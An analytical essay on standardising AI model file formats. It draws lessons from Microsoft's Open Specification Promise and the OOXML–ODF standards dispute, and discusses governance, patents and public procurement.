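A developer can follow a specification exactly and still infringe a patent. Microsoft's *Open Specification Promise* (2006) was meant to remove this risk, and Microsoft later extended it to Office Open XML. In the text filed with the standard, Microsoft "irrevocably promises" not to use the patents needed to implement the specification against anyone who makes, sells or distributes a program, "to the extent it conforms" to the specification. Developers don't have to pay or sign anything. A company loses this protection if it brings or joins a patent suit against Microsoft's implementation of the same specification.

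Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the promise applies to partial implementations and optional features. This matters for small developers, who rarely implement all of a 6,000-page standard.

The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects, advised them not to rely on it. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Microsoft's Open Specification Promise* (2008) makes two main objections:

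- **Later versions.** Microsoft considers each new version separately. For formats that a standards body is revising, it commits itself only while it takes part in the work. The lawyers conclude that Microsoft could in effect revoke the promise whenever a specification changes. This goes a little too far, since older versions would keep their protection, but a word processor that can't safely read new files soon loses its users.
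- **Reused code.** The promise protects code only while it implements the specification. A programmer who copies the part that reads tables into an unrelated program may lose the protection. Free-software licences such as the GPL, however, let people reuse code for any purpose.

Microsoft answers that the promise applies to GPL developers like everyone else, but declines to give a legal opinion on how it fits with the GPL. According to ZDNet's *Open specification promise is true*, the company also pointed to new interoperability principles for its main products.

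The promise also excludes technology that the specification only refers to. Microsoft argues that without this exclusion, a developer could claim free use of patents on whole computers and operating systems. The exclusion is sensible, but PDF's dependence on XFA forms shows that a specification can depend on something large and important just by referring to it.

In *Microsoft Community Promise, and the OSP*, the campaign group End Software Patents raises concerns about what happens if Microsoft sells a patent. The group points out that Microsoft's agreement with Sun required any buyer to honour the same terms, and that Microsoft could have used similar wording here.

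*Microsoft Releases New “Open Specifications Promise” on 35 Web Services Specifications* goes through the promise clause by clause and is more favourable, calling the explicit protection for people further down the distribution chain "helpful". LibreOffice, which is free software, has also continued to support .docx, so the gaps didn't deter every developer. A new standard could still close them easily by covering later versions and binding anyone who buys the patents.

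### How three model formats do

None of the three main model formats clearly passes all six tests.

| Test | Safetensors | GGUF | ONNX | Sources, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | Easy to write from the short public layout | Weak: popular local programs share one engine | Partly: separate converters write it, with some errors | Docs.rs; *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*; Jajal and colleagues |
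| Could a public suite check it? | Yes, the rules cover every byte | Not fully: only the source code explains how to unpack some numbers | With difficulty: existing tests miss many operator combinations | Docs.rs; Debian; Jajal and colleagues |
| Shared control of changes | Partly: a foundation owns it, but Hugging Face's staff lead it | No, Hugging Face employs the lead developers | Mostly: an elected committee runs it | Hugging Face; Willison; ONNX's governance rules |
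| Register of extensions | No, only free-form notes | Partly: popular additions may become standard | Partly: suppliers add operators under their own names | Hugging Face; Debian; ONNX Runtime's documentation |
| Patent terms | Apache 2.0 licence | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 licence | Each project's licence file |
| Standard defaults | Mostly, though PyTorch does not yet save it | Unclear, because the engine fills gaps in the specification | Not always: 4-bit models may use Microsoft's operators | Hugging Face; Debian; ONNX Runtime's documentation |

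ONNX has the best governance and the most difficult task. GGUF's developers could improve its position fairly quickly by documenting every number type, which wouldn't require a committee.

The patent terms leave gaps. The Apache licence lets people who use a project's code also use any contributors' patents the code needs. It is less clear whether it protects a developer who writes a new program from the specification alone, which a running-code rule encourages. The MIT licence does not mention patents. Microsoft's promise, by contrast, protected new programs that followed the specification, but not every later use of their code.

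### One standard or several?

Even a fair standard may have a rival, as Microsoft's Office Open XML did in OpenDocument. In March 2008, just before ISO approved Microsoft's format, Knut Blind, an economist at Berlin University of Technology, defended having both in *A Welfare Analysis of Standards Competition*. He argued that if both designs can improve and nobody knows which is better, choosing one early may leave users with the worse one for decades. He accepted that one standard is usually best if nothing ever changes, because everybody can exchange files and developers pay for only one design.

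Blind compared the two situations on eight points. Only the value of exchanging files with everyone clearly favoured a single document standard, and he thought the loss from having two would be small because most offices exchange documents with relatively few others. The cost of a second standard hardly mattered because both already existed. The remaining points favoured waiting because users had different needs, which might change, experts disagreed about quality, documents last a long time, and competition would encourage suppliers to improve both formats and the converters between them.

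Mobile phones were his main example. Europe settled early on one system, GSM, and mobile phones spread faster there at first. The United States let several systems compete, and the winner, CDMA, later became the basis for the next generation of phones on both continents.

In *An economic analysis of standards competition*, Blind (2011) again concluded that the case for two document standards was clear. He had not weighted the eight points in 2008, but he argued that giving somewhat more weight to file exchange would not change his conclusion. A council that can't open a supplier's spreadsheet might give file exchange much more weight. He also said that rivals must have the rights and technical information they need, or Microsoft would dominate the market for programs that use its format. He thought Microsoft's patent promise and the standards bodies' rules met this condition.

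In *The Standards War between ODF and OOXML*, Tineke Egyedi of Delft University of Technology and Aad Koppenhol of Sun Microsystems reject Blind's starting point, arguing that he treats agreements as if they were products. Competition between products can lower prices and improve quality. But a committee standard is an agreement that lets companies compete on everything else, and a second agreement on the same subject mostly undoes the first. Egyedi compares competing standards to competition between driving on the left and driving on the right.

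She also doubts that waiting reveals the better design. Products often win standards wars through marketing and alliances. People who wanted high-definition disc players delayed buying them for fear of choosing the losing system. Koppenhol attended the committee meetings on Office Open XML, and the two researchers saw no sign that competition with ODF had improved the Office Open XML format.

Koppenhol's employer had submitted the original ODF text and sold a rival to Microsoft Office, so he was not a neutral observer. Egyedi's 2012 report was supported by grants from the Dutch Standardisation Forum, which selects standards for the country's government, and the Open Forum Academy, which promotes research on open standards. Blind's 2008 paper lists no funder.

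The later history of document formats mostly supports Egyedi and Koppenhol. Blind expected converters to improve and a better-informed choice between the formats to follow. Three years later, ISO's experts were still listing ordinary features that did not convert well, and in 2026 customers still have both formats.

### Which argument fits which model format?

The answer depends on how well files convert. Egyedi counts every version of every standard and assumes that each needs a converter to each of the others. With *n* versions in all, that makes

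*n × (n − 1)*

one-way converters. Two versions of one standard and three of another make five, so they need 5 × 4 = 20. She concedes that not every combination will occur in practice.

Files of plain weights need far fewer converters. Developers can choose one of the five formats as a common layout and write converters only to and from it, which takes eight. Converting through the common layout does not alter the weights, because the converter copies the numbers exactly and rewrites only the description around them. Blind's argument works well for these files. Safetensors and GGUF can coexist with little extra work, and GGUF's developers could add 4-bit weights without waiting for anyone else's approval.

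Quantised weights are an exception. Suppose a file stores a weight as 0.06, and the new format allows only multiples of 0.05 in that block. The converter has to write 0.05, and the original value is lost. A developer who keeps the unquantised weights can start again from those, so the best precaution is to publish them too.

Egyedi and Koppenhol's argument fits operator graphs better, because converting a model can change what it computes. Jajal and colleagues found altered outputs in about 1% of the real models they converted. At that rate, a company converting 200 models would expect about two to have altered outputs after one conversion and about four after two successive conversions. It would have to test all 200 to find them.

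Blind's worry about choosing too early is also strongest for graphs, since new architectures keep needing new operators. A reasonable compromise would be to let suppliers compete with their own graph formats until the operators stabilize, and then have a committee approve one. Approving two would give buyers the costs of both with no obvious benefit.

### Is it too soon for a formal standard?

Microsoft's format took about 23 months to go from Ecma's submission to publication by ISO, even on ISO's fast track. If a model-format standard took as long and was published in December 2026, its text would date from January 2025. Engineers would be using newer number types and architectures by the time it was published, and would probably ignore a standard that didn't support them.

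Model formats may not need formal approval. Safetensors became the usual way to distribute open weights without an ISO number, and PDF was popular long before it had one. Public buyers had a stronger reason to want formal approval in 2008, when, as Blind noted, they could refer only to formal standards. By 2011, according to Egyedi, the European Commission had also accepted standards from industry consortia for public purchasing.

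By Blind's reasoning, uncertainty about quality is a reason to wait, but a model's short life is a reason to adopt the format most people already use, because a mistake won't last long. Many customers replace their models every year or two, so a popular informal format is probably good enough for them.

A committee could fix a small core now and leave the rest to versioned extensions. For weights, the core would cover the header, the names and shapes of the matrices, their positions in the file, and the ordinary 16- and 32-bit number types. New number types would go into a register within weeks, without a ballot. For graphs, the core might fix only how a file names each operator and its version, which ONNX already specifies.

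The core has to be small because it is so hard to replace later. Egyedi describes how the designers of XML tried to keep it compatible with its predecessor, SGML, but did not fully succeed. Version 6 of the internet's addressing system doesn't work directly with version 4 either.

A tiny core is also risky because a company could put everything important into its extensions and still call the file standard. The committee could guard against this by requiring each file to list the extensions it uses. A buyer could then accept only extensions that two unrelated engines support.

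### Foundations and public buyers

Somebody has to enforce these rules, and a foundation can do so early by refusing a change before any customer depends on it. If the foundation owns the format's name, as the Linux Foundation does with safetensors, it could also reserve that name for programs that pass the tests. But it can't make a company choose particular defaults, and a company that dislikes its decisions can start another consortium.

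Foundations may also listen more to suppliers than to users. Egyedi calls standardisation a failing market because users hardly organise, while standards bodies depend on industry money and new projects, which gives them a reason to start overlapping work.

Public buyers can withhold business from vendors. Egyedi cites estimates that they account for 16–30% of Europe's IT market. Dutch public bodies must ask for the relevant standards on an official list or explain why they didn't. British government bodies have had to follow open-standards rules in their IT specifications since November 2012, according to the UK government's *Open Standards Principles* (2015).

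But a buyer can easily ask for the wrong thing. Microsoft Office, for example, could satisfy the British rule on ODF. European tender law also requires buyers to accept equivalent solutions, and Egyedi thinks this can undermine a common standard. She expects companies to fight over the selection lists as hard as they fought in the committees. She advises governments to send their own experts to the committees instead of only choosing among finished standards.

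The two methods work best together, with a foundation maintaining the tests and buyers requiring suppliers to pass them. A council renting a tuned open-weight model could add a contract clause saying it will pay only after its staff have loaded the delivered files, including the adapter, in two unrelated engines with default settings, and both have passed the tests. The supplier of a closed model could not meet that condition, so a council wanting one would have to drop the clause.
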